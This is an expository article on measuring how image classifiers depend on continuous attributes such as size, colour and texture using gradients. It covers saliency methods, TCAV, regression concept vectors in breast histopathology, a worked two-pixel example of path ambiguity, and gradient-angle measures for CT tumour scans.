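# Using gradients to measure how an image classifier depends on size, colour and other continuous attributes

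## What it means to ask how a classifier responds to size or colour

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a number for each of several classes, such as "malignant" and "benign". Most classifiers are neural networks. Training on labelled images sets their internal numbers, often millions of them, and no programmer writes a rule that separates the classes. People who use a classifier may therefore know how often it is right without knowing what its output depends on. They usually want to know about attributes such as size or colour rather than pixels. For example, a radiologist wants to know whether a prediction depends on tumour size, and a zoologist whether a species label depends on fur colour.

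Size and colour are continuous attributes, which are nameable properties of an image that vary by degrees. A formula or a trained model can compute many such attributes from the pixels. The attribute and the classifier's output are then both functions of the same image, and calculus gives the rate at which each changes as the pixels change. Comparing these rates yields a number for how much the classifier depends on the attribute. Several research groups have built measures on this idea, many of them for medical images. The measures can disagree, in large part because the question of how a classifier responds to an attribute is ambiguous.

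### Pixels, scores and gradients

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network whose input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. We call this list, or vector, x. Every possible image of this size is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions.

The network turns x into its output through a series of layers. An early layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it, sets negative results to zero and, in some layers, keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The last layers combine the results into one number per class. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers they produce are called activations. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, 9,216 activations enter the final group of layers, so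 the image is also a point in a second space with fewer dimensions, and we can also compute rates of change there.

The score f(x) that a classifier gives one class for image x can be a logit, a probability or a log-odds, and the choice affects any rate of change computed from it. A logit is the raw number from the last layer. Softmax converts the logits of all the classes into probabilities that add up to 1. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores to search for images that a network scores highly for a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. Probability also changes more slowly with the log-odds when it is near 0 or 1. The rate is 0.25 per unit of log-odds at p = 0.5, but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. An attribute with a constant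 effect on the log-odds would therefore appear about 25 times weaker in an image where p = 0.99 than in one where p = 0.5 if the effect were measured in probability.

The gradient of f at x, written ∇f(x), lists the rate at which f changes as each pixel value changes. If v lists a small change to each pixel, adding v to the image changes f by approximately ∇f(x) · v, the sum of each pixel's rate multiplied by its change. This sum is the directional derivative of f along v. This approximates the network as a linear function near x, which is how Simonyan and colleagues justify using the gradient.

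The approximation can fail a short distance from the point where the gradient is computed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Its gradient is zero on the flat part, although the variable accounts for the whole rise.

### Where a map points and what it leaves open

A pixel attribution method scores pixels or regions by their importance to a prediction and usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the image. An early example, Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map, shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. Five other methods appear often in the literature.

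- Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues in *Grad-CAM* (2016), weights each filter's grid of activations in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, sums the grids and keeps the positive part as a coarse heatmap.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, such as an all-black one, to the real image and multiplies each pixel's average by the amount the pixel changed.
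- Occlusion, as Zeiler and Fergus carried it out, covers one part of the image after another with a grey square and records how the output changes.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, greys out random sets of superpixels (patches of similar, adjoining pixels) and fits a linear model that gives each patch a weight.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, credits each input feature with the change in the expected output when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

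Heatmaps are still the most common presentation of their kind, according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025). These methods all assign numbers to locations in the image. Each location has a colour, a brightness, a texture and part of an outline, and a single number does not show how much each of these contributed to the classifier's output.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the problem with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The heatmap marks the bird's head, especially a black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether their colour, their shape or both mattered. The heatmaps for other birds helped little, since almost all of them marked the head or upper body whatever the species. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) describes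 the same problem with colour, pattern and texture.

To make the original saliency map for a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues compute three rates per pixel, one for each colour channel, and keep only the largest magnitude. The map therefore does not show whether the score would rise with more red or with less blue.

Some attributes are not confined to one part of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro", because the sepia tone covers the whole picture. Similarly, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes the evidence that an image is machine-made as a texture statistic spread over the image, whereas a heatmap works best for a compact object.

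Heatmaps are also hard to compare across images, whereas an attribute such as size keeps its meaning from one image to the next. The pixel in row 40, column 90 may show a beak in one photograph and sky in another, so averaging heatmaps over a dataset reveals little about the classifier in general. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes heatmaps as inherently local explanations that give no insight into what a network encodes internally. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that they do not break a network's internal activity into features that can be followed across images.

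### Attributes as functions of the image

An attribute function g(x) is a formula or trained model that computes an attribute from the image x. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the perimeter and circularity of a cell as examples of attributes for which an expert can write a formula. Most attributes have no known formula, so g has to be a model trained on labelled examples.

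Image moments, which are weighted sums over the pixels, give a simple way to describe a bright object on a black background. *Feature Gradient Flow for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Garneau and Fletcher, 2022) uses three of them for tumours in CT scans. Let I(u) be the grey value of the pixel at position u.

- Brightness is the sum of all grey values: B = Σ I(u).
- Extent is the average squared distance from the object's centre, with bright pixels counting for more. The centre is μ = Σ u I(u) / B, and the extent is E = Σ I(u) |u − μ|² / B.
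- Log aspect ratio is log σ₁ − log σ₂. Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads (standard deviations) of the grey values along the object's longest and shortest axes, that is, the square roots of the two eigenvalues of the covariance matrix C = Σ I(u)(u − μ)(u − μ)ᵀ / B.

A uniform disc of radius 10 pixels has an extent of 50, half the squared radius, and a log aspect ratio of 0. An ellipse twice as long as it is wide has a log aspect ratio of log 2, about 0.69. The formulas do not match the everyday words perfectly. Brightness as defined here increases when an object gets larger at the same shade of grey, so it mixes size with intensity. Extent does not depend on overall intensity, because doubling every grey value doubles both its numerator and its denominator.

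All three change smoothly with the pixels (except the aspect ratio at a perfect circle), so they have gradients. The number of pixels brighter than some threshold would be useless here as a measure of size, because a tiny change in the image almost never alters the count, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

The gradient of brightness is 1 at every pixel. Differentiating the formula for extent gives a rate of (|u − μ|² − E) / B for the pixel at position u. For the disc of radius 10, brightening a pixel more than about 7 pixels from the centre raises the extent, and brightening a closer one lowers it. The rate grows with distance, so a black background pixel 100 pixels from the centre has a rate about 140 times that of one just outside the edge, at distance 11. Brightening pixels in the far corners of the frame therefore raises this measure of size fastest, but it doesn't make the disc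 larger.

### Why "the derivative with respect to size" has no value yet

A tumour in an image can grow by 10% in extent in many ways. It can swell uniformly, lengthen at one end, or gain a faint halo. These changes all move g by the same amount, but they need not move f equally, since a classifier may react strongly to a halo and hardly at all to uniform swelling.

Bai and colleagues point out that infinitely many image changes produce any given change in an attribute, because an image has thousands of dimensions and the attribute has one. For example, one can change an object's colour alone, or change its colour and its shape together. Suppose a change v raises the attribute g by one unit, and w is any change with ∇g · w = 0. To a first approximation, v + w also raises g by one unit, but it changes the score f by ∇f · v + ∇f · w. The second term can take any value unless the gradients of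 f and g lie along the same line, in which case it is zero and the rate is the same for every path. Otherwise, the derivative of the score with respect to size has no definite value until someone chooses the path along which the size changes.

One candidate for the path stays within the set of realistic images. Most arrays of 150,528 numbers look like static. Realistic images form a thin set, called the data manifold, within the space of all such arrays. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher, 2024) illustrates this with white ellipses on a black background. Stretching an ellipse produces another image in the set. Changing the pixels along the gradient of the aspect ratio instead produces an image that no longer looks like an ellipse, even though the formula for aspect ratio returns the desired value.

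A classifier's output for such an image is hard to interpret because the training data contained nothing similar. The same concern applies to occlusion. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may drop simply because the altered image is unnatural. Asking how f changes as size varies among realistic images avoids this problem and narrows the choice of path, but in general it does not determine a single path. A tumour can become larger while keeping its texture or while becoming more ragged, and both paths can stay on the manifold of realistic images.

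### A classifier with two pixels

The smallest possible example makes the ambiguity exact. Let an image consist of a left pixel x₁ and a right pixel x₂, and let the classifier score, a logit, be

f = 3x₁ + x₂.

The attributes of interest are brightness b = x₁ + x₂, contrast c = x₁ − x₂, and left-pixel brightness l = x₁. The gradients are (3, 1) for f, (1, 1) for b, (1, −1) for c and (1, 0) for l. Because f and the attributes are all linear, these gradients are the same for every image and the approximations above are exact.

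How much weight does the classifier give to brightness? Substituting the definitions shows that

f = 2b + c, and also f = b + 2l.

Both equations are correct for every image. Brightness has weight 2 in the first and weight 1 in the second, even though the classifier is the same, because the other attribute on the list has changed. The weight 2 is the rate at which f rises with brightness when contrast stays constant, so both pixels brighten equally. The weight 1 is the rate when the left pixel stays constant, so only the right pixel brightens.

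The same problem arises in thermodynamics, where the rate at which pressure changes with volume depends on whether temperature or entropy is held constant. Oregon State University's *Partial Derivatives*, a set of teaching notes, therefore recommends writing the quantity held constant as a subscript. Calculus Subwiki's *Meaning of partial derivative depends on entire coordinate system* works through a linear case much like this one.

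For any number t, the change (t, 1 − t) raises brightness by 1 and changes f by 3t + (1 − t) = 1 + 2t. The effect on f of raising brightness by 1 can therefore be any number, depending on which t we choose.

| How brightness rises by 1 | Change in (x₁, x₂) | Change in f |
|---|---|---|
| Both pixels equally; contrast constant | (1/2, 1/2) | 2 |
| Right pixel only; left pixel constant | (0, 1) | 1 |
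| Left pixel only | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Left pixel darkens, right pixel brightens | (−1/2, 3/2) | 0 |
| Along realistic images with x₂ = 2x₁ | (1/3, 2/3) | 5/3 |

The change in the first row, (1/2, 1/2), is the smallest pixel change that raises brightness by 1, measured by straight-line distance. It follows the gradient of b, and any movement perpendicular to the gradient would add length without adding brightness. This makes it an attractive default, but the answer then depends on the units. If a camera records the left pixel with numbers twice as large, the smallest change in the recorded numbers is (0.4, 0.8). That is (0.2, 0.8) on the old scale, and f rises by 1.4 per unit of brightness instead of 2. Hidden layers raise the same issue, since each layer is in effect a new way of recording the image.

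The last row shows the effect of staying on the data manifold. If the right pixel is twice as bright as the left in every real image, the manifold is a line, so only one path is left. For brightness to rise by 1 along this line, the left pixel must gain 1/3 and the right pixel 2/3, so f rises by 3 × 1/3 + 2/3 = 5/3. The two equations for f now agree. When brightness rises by 1, contrast falls by 1/3, so the first equation gives 2 − 1/3. The left pixel rises by 1/3, so the second gives 1 + 2/3.

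For brightness, the gap between 2 and 5/3 is modest. For contrast, the two paths give responses of opposite sign. The smallest pixel change that raises contrast by 1 is (1/2, −1/2), and it raises f by 1. On the manifold, contrast equals −x₁ and f equals 5x₁, so f falls by 5 for every unit increase in contrast. Two people could therefore report opposite responses to contrast and both have calculated correctly.

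A pixel attribution method would not reveal any of this. For the image (1, 2) and a black baseline, integrated gradients credits the left pixel with 3 and the right pixel with 2. Sundararajan and colleagues show that for non-linear functions such credits also depend on the path from the baseline to the image, but for a linear score like this one, every path gives the same credits. Even with the pixel credits fixed, the weight of brightness is still undetermined.

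### The same ambiguity in medicine

This problem has also arisen in research on heart disease. Total blood cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments that used diets to change patients' total cholesterol. Some found more heart disease with higher cholesterol, and others found less. Such results can conflict because one diet may raise the total through LDL and another through HDL, which have opposite effects on the risk.

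Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention on such a sum ambiguous. In their invented figures, setting total cholesterol to "medium" gives a patient a 10% chance of heart disease if the cholesterol is mostly HDL and an 80% chance if it is mostly LDL. They consider it honest to report the whole range or to call the effect indeterminate, but misleading to report a single figure as if it were the only one. A randomised trial would produce such a single figure, and its data would not show that the figure depended on the diet chosen to change the patients' cholesterol.

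They also describe the harmless case. If the two kinds of cholesterol affected the heart only through their total, every diet that produced a given total would have the same result. The counterpart in the two-pixel example is a classifier with the score 3x₁ + 3x₂. This equals 3b, so its rate of change with brightness is 3 along every path. Image classifiers rarely meet this condition. In their work on tumours, Jin and colleagues do not expect a handful of nameable attributes to reproduce a deep network's decisions exactly, so we should also expect some dependence on the path.

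### Three questions in one

Even with a path in hand, "does the classifier use size?" can mean at least three things.

An attribute is encoded in a model if someone could work it out from the activations in a hidden layer, but this does not establish that the output depends on it. Achtibat and colleagues observe that an image can strongly activate part of a network without that part mattering to the prediction. Suppose the two-pixel classifier has a hidden layer that holds b and c, and let d = x₁ − 3x₂ be a new attribute. The hidden layer encodes d perfectly, since d = 2c − b. Yet the gradient of d is (1, −3), its dot product with (3, 1) is zero, and the smallest pixel change that raises d leaves f unchanged.

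Bai and colleagues ask how the output responds to the attribute, meaning the rate at which the prediction changes when the attribute changes slightly. One can ask this about a single image without knowing the right label, but the answer depends on the path along which the attribute changes. Along the realistic images, where x₂ = 2x₁, the attribute d that seemed not to matter equals −5x₁, and f falls by 1 for every unit that d rises.

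We can also ask whether a classifier's accuracy depends on the attribute. Jin and colleagues, in the paper with the ellipses, start from the principle that if a model depends on an attribute, removing the attribute should harm its performance. Their motivating example is Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks the hippocampus, a part of the brain. Doctors know that hippocampal volume is informative, but that does not show that a network trained on brain scans uses it. Measuring accuracy requires labelled test images, and accuracy can stay the same when the output changes. Suppose the two-pixel classifier reports "positive" whenever f exceeds 10, and the test set contains a negative image (1, 2) and a positive image (3, 6), with scores of 5 and 15. Brightening both pixels by 1/2 raises the scores to 7 and 17, but both classifications are still correct. If the images had scored 9 and 11, the same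 change would have pushed the negative one over the threshold and halved the accuracy.

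## Nuclear size and texture in breast tissue, measured by regression on hidden activations

A hidden layer can encode an attribute that doesn't affect the output, so showing that a classifier uses the attribute requires evidence about both the layer and the output. One family of methods finds a direction in the layer along which the attribute increases, then computes how fast the classifier's score changes along that direction. The original version handles concepts that are either present or absent. A Swiss group adapted it to measured quantities and tested it on a classifier of breast cancer tissue.

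### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original version. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one hidden layer. A linear classifier learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side. About 30 pictures of a concept were enough for some of the paper's experiments.

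Let a(x) be the activations for image x, and treat the zebra logit f as a function of them. The sensitivity of the logit to stripes is the directional derivative

D(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · v.

The TCAV score (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is the share of zebra images for which D(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 means a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra logit for 90% of those images. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time. They accept a concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5.

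This procedure is poorly suited to a quantity such as the area of a cell nucleus. Every nucleus has an area, so the analyst has to choose an arbitrary cut-off above which nuclei count as large. A nucleus just above the cut-off then counts as much as a far larger one, and a different cut-off can give a different vector. The score also ignores how much the logit changes, so TCAV is 1 even if the logit rises by a negligible amount in every image. Kim and colleagues note that a different score could take the amount of change into account.

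### Regression instead of classification

*Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) replaces the linear classifier with a linear regression, which needs no cut-off or random pictures. It starts from images with a measured attribute g and finds the vector v that minimizes the sum of squared differences between v · a(x) and g(x). This v is the regression concept vector, or RCV.

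The sensitivity D(x) is again the derivative of f along v. Here, though, f is the probability of tumour rather than a logit, so D(x) shrinks on images where that probability is close to 0 or 1.

To summarise many images, they define a bidirectional relevance score:

Br = R² × (mean of D / standard deviation of D).

R² is the share of the attribute's variation that the regression accounts for. A vector that barely predicts the attribute gets a score near zero, however strongly the output responds to that vector. The score's sign shows whether the tumour probability rises or falls as the attribute increases. The last step divides all the scores by the largest absolute value among them, so one attribute always scores 1 or −1.

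Suppose R² is 0.5 and the sensitivities have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Br is then 0.25 before the final scaling. If every sensitivity were ten times larger, the mean and standard deviation would both grow tenfold and Br would still be 0.25. Br therefore reflects how consistent the sensitivities are across images, but it does not measure how much the tumour probability would change if nuclei grew by 10%.

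### Six measurements of cell nuclei

Pathologists using the Nottingham system grade breast tumours partly by how much the nuclei vary in size, shape and texture. Graziani and colleagues turned this criterion into six measurements, each averaged over the nuclei in an image patch.

- Area is the size of the nucleus.
- Eccentricity measures how elongated it is.
- The Euler number is, by its standard definition, the number of separate pieces in a shape minus the number of holes.
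- Contrast, correlation and angular second moment (ASM) are texture measures named after Robert Haralick, computed from the grey levels of neighbouring pixels. Contrast is high when neighbours differ sharply, correlation when one neighbour's grey level predicts the other's, and ASM when the texture is uniform.

The classifier was ResNet101, a convolutional network pretrained on the photographs in ImageNet and then trained further on more than 40,000 patches from Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, two collections of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. It separated tumour from non-tumour patches with 92.4% accuracy, against 98.7% for a leading system trained on far more patches. The regressions used 300 patches of breast tissue from a different dataset, in which annotators had outlined the nuclei but not labelled tumours. Sensitivities were then computed on 300 patches from Camelyon17.

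Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so sharper texture inside the nuclei tended to raise the tumour probability. Correlation had the strongest effect by Br (−1) and a TCAV score of 0.1. Both scores indicate that more correlated texture pushed most patches towards "non-tumour".

The two scores gave different results for the Euler number. Its R² varied widely between runs and averaged almost zero, which led Graziani and colleagues to suspect that its vectors were random directions. Over 30 repetitions, the Euler number was still significant under TCAV, with a p-value of 0.01, but not under Br, with a p-value of 1.0. This favours Br only modestly, because the TCAV result was exactly at the significance threshold of 0.01, and multiplying by an R² near zero guarantees a Br near zero.

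Nobody knew in advance which attributes the network used, so the experiment could not show that the scores were right. Graziani and colleagues point out that the Nottingham system also treats dark-staining nuclei as a warning sign, which fits the result for contrast. But a faulty measure could also agree with pathologists. Graziani and colleagues had also computed the correlation between each attribute and the network's output, without using gradients, and report that TCAV and Br mirrored it. Contrast had the largest correlation coefficient, 0.41.

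### Pooling, ridge regression and a second set of scores

The grids of activations in a convolutional layer can hold millions of numbers when flattened into one list, while the regression had 300 patches to learn from. With more numbers than patches, a regression can usually fit all the measurements perfectly in infinitely many ways, and most of those fits fail on new patches. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues made three changes in response in *Concept attribution* (2020). They reduced each grid to its average or its maximum, a step called global pooling. They tried ridge regression, which penalises the length of v. They also specified that R² should measure prediction on unseen images.

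Pooling the activations raised R² in the deep layers but often lowered it in early ones. In the last layer tested, taking the maximum raised R² from 0.46 to 0.60 for area and from 0.50 to 0.70 for ASM. In the first layer, flattened activations gave an R² between 0.28 and 0.37 for the four remaining attributes, and averaging reduced all four to zero. Ridge regression on the pooled activations of the last layer added little, with an R² of 0.71 for ASM.

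They dropped eccentricity and the Euler number because the network had not learned them well enough, and recomputed the other scores.

| Attribute | p-value of TCAV, 2018 | p-value of Br, 2018 | TCAV, 2020 | Br, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Correlation | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −1 |
| ASM | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Area | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
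| Eccentricity | 0.02 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Euler number | 0.01 | 1.0 | – | – |

Unusually, area has a positive Br despite a TCAV score of 0.34, which means that larger nuclei lowered the tumour probability in about two thirds of the patches. This can happen if a minority of patches had large positive sensitivities. Pathologists give larger nuclei higher grades, so a reader would conclude from Br alone that the network agreed with them, but from TCAV alone that it disagreed.

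The 2020 paper also extends Br to more than two classes, using the logit of each class instead of a probability. For handwritten digits, this gives a ten-by-ten table with one score for each pairing of a true digit with an output. According to the table for eccentricity, stretching a 3 vertically makes the network more likely to classify it as a 9, a 7 or a 5.

A simpler test, on images of only zeros and ones, shows a limit of the score. The network had one hidden layer followed by a logistic output, so f is the logistic function of w · a(x) plus a constant, for some fixed weights w. The sensitivity is then p(1 − p) times w · v, where p is the predicted probability. For a given attribute, w · v is the same in every image, so only its sign remains when we divide the mean by the standard deviation. The size of Br then depends only on R² and on a factor common to all attributes. The reported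 scores are close to this pattern, with R² of 0.95 for area, 0.91 for perimeter and 0.91 for eccentricity, and Br of −1, −0.92 and 0.92 respectively. In such a network, Br ranks attributes by how well the layer encodes them, not by how much the output depends on them.

TCAV gave eccentricity a score of 1, and area and perimeter scores of 0. Graziani and colleagues criticize it for identifying only eccentricity as relevant. But under the two-sided test that Kim and colleagues proposed, a score of 0 is as far from the neutral value of 0.5 as a score of 1, and means the effect is consistently negative.

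### What the regression finds with two pixels

The vector depends on the images used to fit it. In the two-pixel classifier, f = 3x₁ + x₂, the pixels can serve as the hidden layer. If the images vary freely, regressing brightness on the pixels gives (1, 1), the gradient of brightness.

Now suppose that x₂ = 2x₁ in every image. Brightness is then 3x₁, and a vector (v₁, v₂) predicts it perfectly whenever v₁ + 2v₂ = 3. The vector (1, 1) satisfies this equation, but so do (3, 0) and (0, 1.5). Standard software returns the shortest (minimum-norm) solution, (0.6, 1.2), which points along the line on which the images lie.

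The 2020 paper scales the vector to unit length. With that scaling, the sensitivity of f is 2.24 along (0.6, 1.2) and 2.83 along (1, 1), measured as the change in the logit per unit of distance in the layer. A unit step raises brightness by 1.34 in the first direction and 1.41 in the second. Dividing each sensitivity by the matching rise in brightness gives 5/3 and 2 per unit of brightness, the same two values as for the path along realistic images and for the smallest pixel change.

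The results for the other attributes are worse. On these images the contrast x₁ − x₂ equals −x₁, and its shortest vector is (−0.2, −0.4), opposite to the one for brightness. Its sensitivity is −2.24, whereas the gradient of contrast, (1, −1), would give 1.41. The attribute d = x₁ − 3x₂ also gets a sensitivity of −2.24, although the smallest pixel change that raises d leaves f unchanged. R² is 1 in all these cases, so it does not reveal these errors. Br is undefined because the sensitivity is the same in every image, which makes the standard deviation zero. Graziani and colleagues acknowledge that the score becomes infinite in this case.

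Something similar happened with the zeros and ones. Zeros are rounder than ones and have longer outlines. The vectors for eccentricity and perimeter formed an angle of 174 degrees, so they pointed in nearly opposite directions.

If the two-pixel images deviated slightly from the line, ordinary regression would recover (1, 1) exactly, because brightness is a linear function of the pixels. With ridge regression, the vector would stay near (0.6, 1.2) until the deviations were large relative to the penalty. A penalty that improves predictions on new images can therefore prevent the vector from matching the attribute's gradient.

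### Other formulas for the same direction

The derivative is one of several ways to measure the effect of a direction v. The methods that score pixels have counterparts that score a direction in a hidden layer, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists several of them. The table applies five to the two-pixel image (1, 2), once with v along (1, 1) and once with v along (1, 2). In both cases v has unit length, and a · v is the amount of v in the activations a.

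| Method | What it computes | v along (1, 1) | v along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇f · v | 2.83 | 2.24 |
| SmoothGrad | Average of ∇f · v after adding random noise to a | 2.83 | 2.24 |
| Gradient × input | (∇f · v)(a · v) | 6 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | (a · v) times the average of ∇f · v as the amount of v grows from zero to its actual value | 6 | 5 |
| Occlusion | f(a) minus f after removing the amount of v from a | 6 | 5 |

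Fel and colleagues prove that if f is affine (a weighted sum w · a plus a constant) and the activations vary along v, the average of each method's squared value over the images is (w · v)² times a positive constant. All of these methods therefore show no dependence exactly when w · v = 0.

For the attribute d, all five formulas give zero along its gradient (1, −3), but none does along the vector that regression finds on the line of images. So in the affine case, changing the formula cannot correct for a badly chosen direction. The formulas can also differ in sign. The fitted vector for contrast points the opposite way from the one for brightness, and along it the gradient is −2.24 but gradient × input is 5, because both factors in that product are negative.

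### When the network is not linear

Real networks are nonlinear between the chosen layer and the output, so a derivative may not predict the effect of a noticeable change. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) introduce RCAV, which keeps the concept vector but takes a finite step along it, usually of length 10, and measures the change in the class probability.

They also used the Camelyon16 slides to build a kind of test that the nuclei experiment lacked. They raised the contrast of only the cancerous tissue, so that a classifier could learn to rely on contrast, then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how the prediction changed. The finite step ranked the images in nearly the right order of sensitivity, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1. The gradient score from TCAV had a correlation of −0.09, no better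 than chance. Given pairs of images, the finite step identified the more sensitive one 92% of the time and the gradient 45%. On pictures of clothes with altered textures, the gap was much smaller, at 64% against 53%.

Pfau and colleagues blame the gradient's linear approximation. The choice of score may also have contributed. Their method and the test both measure a change in probability, whereas TCAV as first defined uses the logit. These two measures can rank images differently when the classifier is nearly certain about some of them. Whatever the cause, a TCAV score for a whole class gives little reason to trust the sensitivities of the individual images used to compute it.

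Their second test concerned significance. They asked whether a network used texture to recognise great white sharks and colour to recognise aprons, and expected the answer to be no because the concepts seemed unrelated to the classes. Under the t-test from TCAV, every such concept was significant. They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept pictures, refits the vector and checks how often the shuffled vectors score as high as the real one. After correction for multiple tests, none of the concepts was significant. However, a network could have learned something about the colour of aprons, so the expected answer may be wrong.

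A finite step does not help if the attribute is a curved function of the activations, because both a concept activation vector and an RCV assume a straight direction. A layer can encode an attribute non-linearly, so a linear classifier may fail to separate a concept's images in that layer even if the model has learned the concept. The usual reasoning, which *FastCAV* (2025) describes, is therefore risky, because it takes such a failure to mean that the model did not learn the concept properly. A low R² for eccentricity shows that this layer has no good straight direction for it, but the network may still use the shape of nuclei.

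### The layer and the comparison images

The analyst also has to choose a layer, and the result can depend on that choice, much as recording the left pixel on a different scale changed the response to brightness. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that adjacent layers in real networks often give inconsistent importance scores for the same concept, and that a concept's score also includes the contributions of concepts correlated with it.

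These problems matter because the method is still in use. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses RCVs during training to keep a network's activations close to chosen medical concepts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applies a similar method to models that take images and text. A second model rates each image for each concept, a regression on the activations finds each concept's direction, and a sum of derivatives over the images ranks the concepts.

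When a concept is either present or absent, the choice of random pictures also causes variation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give the example of a TCAV score that is 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept activation vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and that the variance of each image's sensitivity falls at the same rate. Experiments with images, text and tables agreed with these results.

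In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew. They trace this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero, where a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign and so change whether the image counts toward the score. They recommend using one large random set to get a stable vector. To get a stable score, they recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the results.

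Using more random pictures reduces sampling noise, but researchers must still decide which pictures count as random. The simplest concept vector is the mean activation of the concept pictures minus that of the random pictures, so any shift in the random pictures' mean directly changes the vector. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, call the choice of non-concept examples rather arbitrary. They demonstrate the danger with an attack that manipulates the vector to push the sensitivities of three image classes towards signs chosen in advance. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept, learned from two different datasets, pointed in quite different directions.

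An RCV doesn't need a random set, but it depends in a similar way on the patches used for the regression. The breast tissue study took these patches from one dataset and measured sensitivities on another, and it did not test whether "larger nuclei" was the same direction in both.

### Soft votes in α-TCAV

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) addresses the flipping votes by replacing each image's vote of 0 or 1 with Φ(αD), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the vote moves from 0 to 1. A sensitivity of exactly zero counts as one half, and very large values of α give ordinary TCAV.

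Their preferred setting divides each image's sensitivity by its standard error, which reflects the uncertainty in the concept vector. If the sensitivity D is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.1, the soft vote is Φ(0.2), or about 0.58. A new sample that moved D to −0.02 would lower the soft vote to 0.42, whereas the ordinary vote would fall from 1 to 0. If the errors are normally distributed and all values of the true sensitivity were equally plausible beforehand, the soft vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

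Schnoor and colleagues therefore recommend using all the pictures for a single vector instead of dividing them among runs, which conflicts with Wenkmann and Garreau's advice. Under Schnoor and colleagues' normal model, a different setting of α gives the same average score as the repeated-run method, with about a third less variance.

Soft votes reduce the instability but don't eliminate it. For an image whose true sensitivity is zero, the preferred soft vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many pictures the analyst collects. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a coin flip between 0 and 1. For any other image, more pictures shrink the standard error and push the vote towards 0 or 1, even if the true sensitivity is tiny. A concept can therefore get a stable score near 1 even if it hardly changes the classifier's output.

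## Tumour brightness, extent and shape in CT scans, measured by the angle between gradients

To find a regression concept vector, an analyst fits one direction to measurements from a few hundred images, and a different set of images can give a different direction. An attribute with a formula doesn't need this step. The analyst can compare its gradient, which can point in a different direction for each image, directly with the gradient of the classifier score. Jin and colleagues did this in their 2022 paper on feature gradient flow, for a network that predicts from a CT scan whether a head or neck tumour will spread to distant parts of the body.

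Size was a natural attribute to check because tumour volume is known to predict how patients with these cancers fare, and models that seem to extract something subtler from a scan may only be tracking volume. *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* reports rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.85 between volume and the predictions of two models built on hand-designed image measurements. For two of three convolutional networks, the correlation was above 0.5. *Vulnerabilities of radiomics* examines a popular set of four measurements for predicting cancer patients' survival. The measurements predicted survival just as well after researchers put the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in random order, which destroys any texture. Three of the four had correlations of 0.76 to 0.99 with tumour volume. However, large tumours also differ from small ones in other ways, so a correlation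 across patients doesn't establish that a network responds to size itself.

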